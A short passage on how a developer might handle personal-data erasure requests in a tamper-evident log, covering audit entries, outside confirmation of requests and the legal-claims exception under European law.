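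A developer could also use erasure as an excuse to destroy evidence. Each erasure needs a log entry with the leaf's position, the date and the legal ground, but not the person's name. Someone outside the company should confirm that the request is real before the developer deletes anything. If a lawsuit is under way, the developer may have to keep the document despite the request, since European law makes an exception for data needed in legal claims. It can then move the text and salt to restricted storage and delete them when the case ends.
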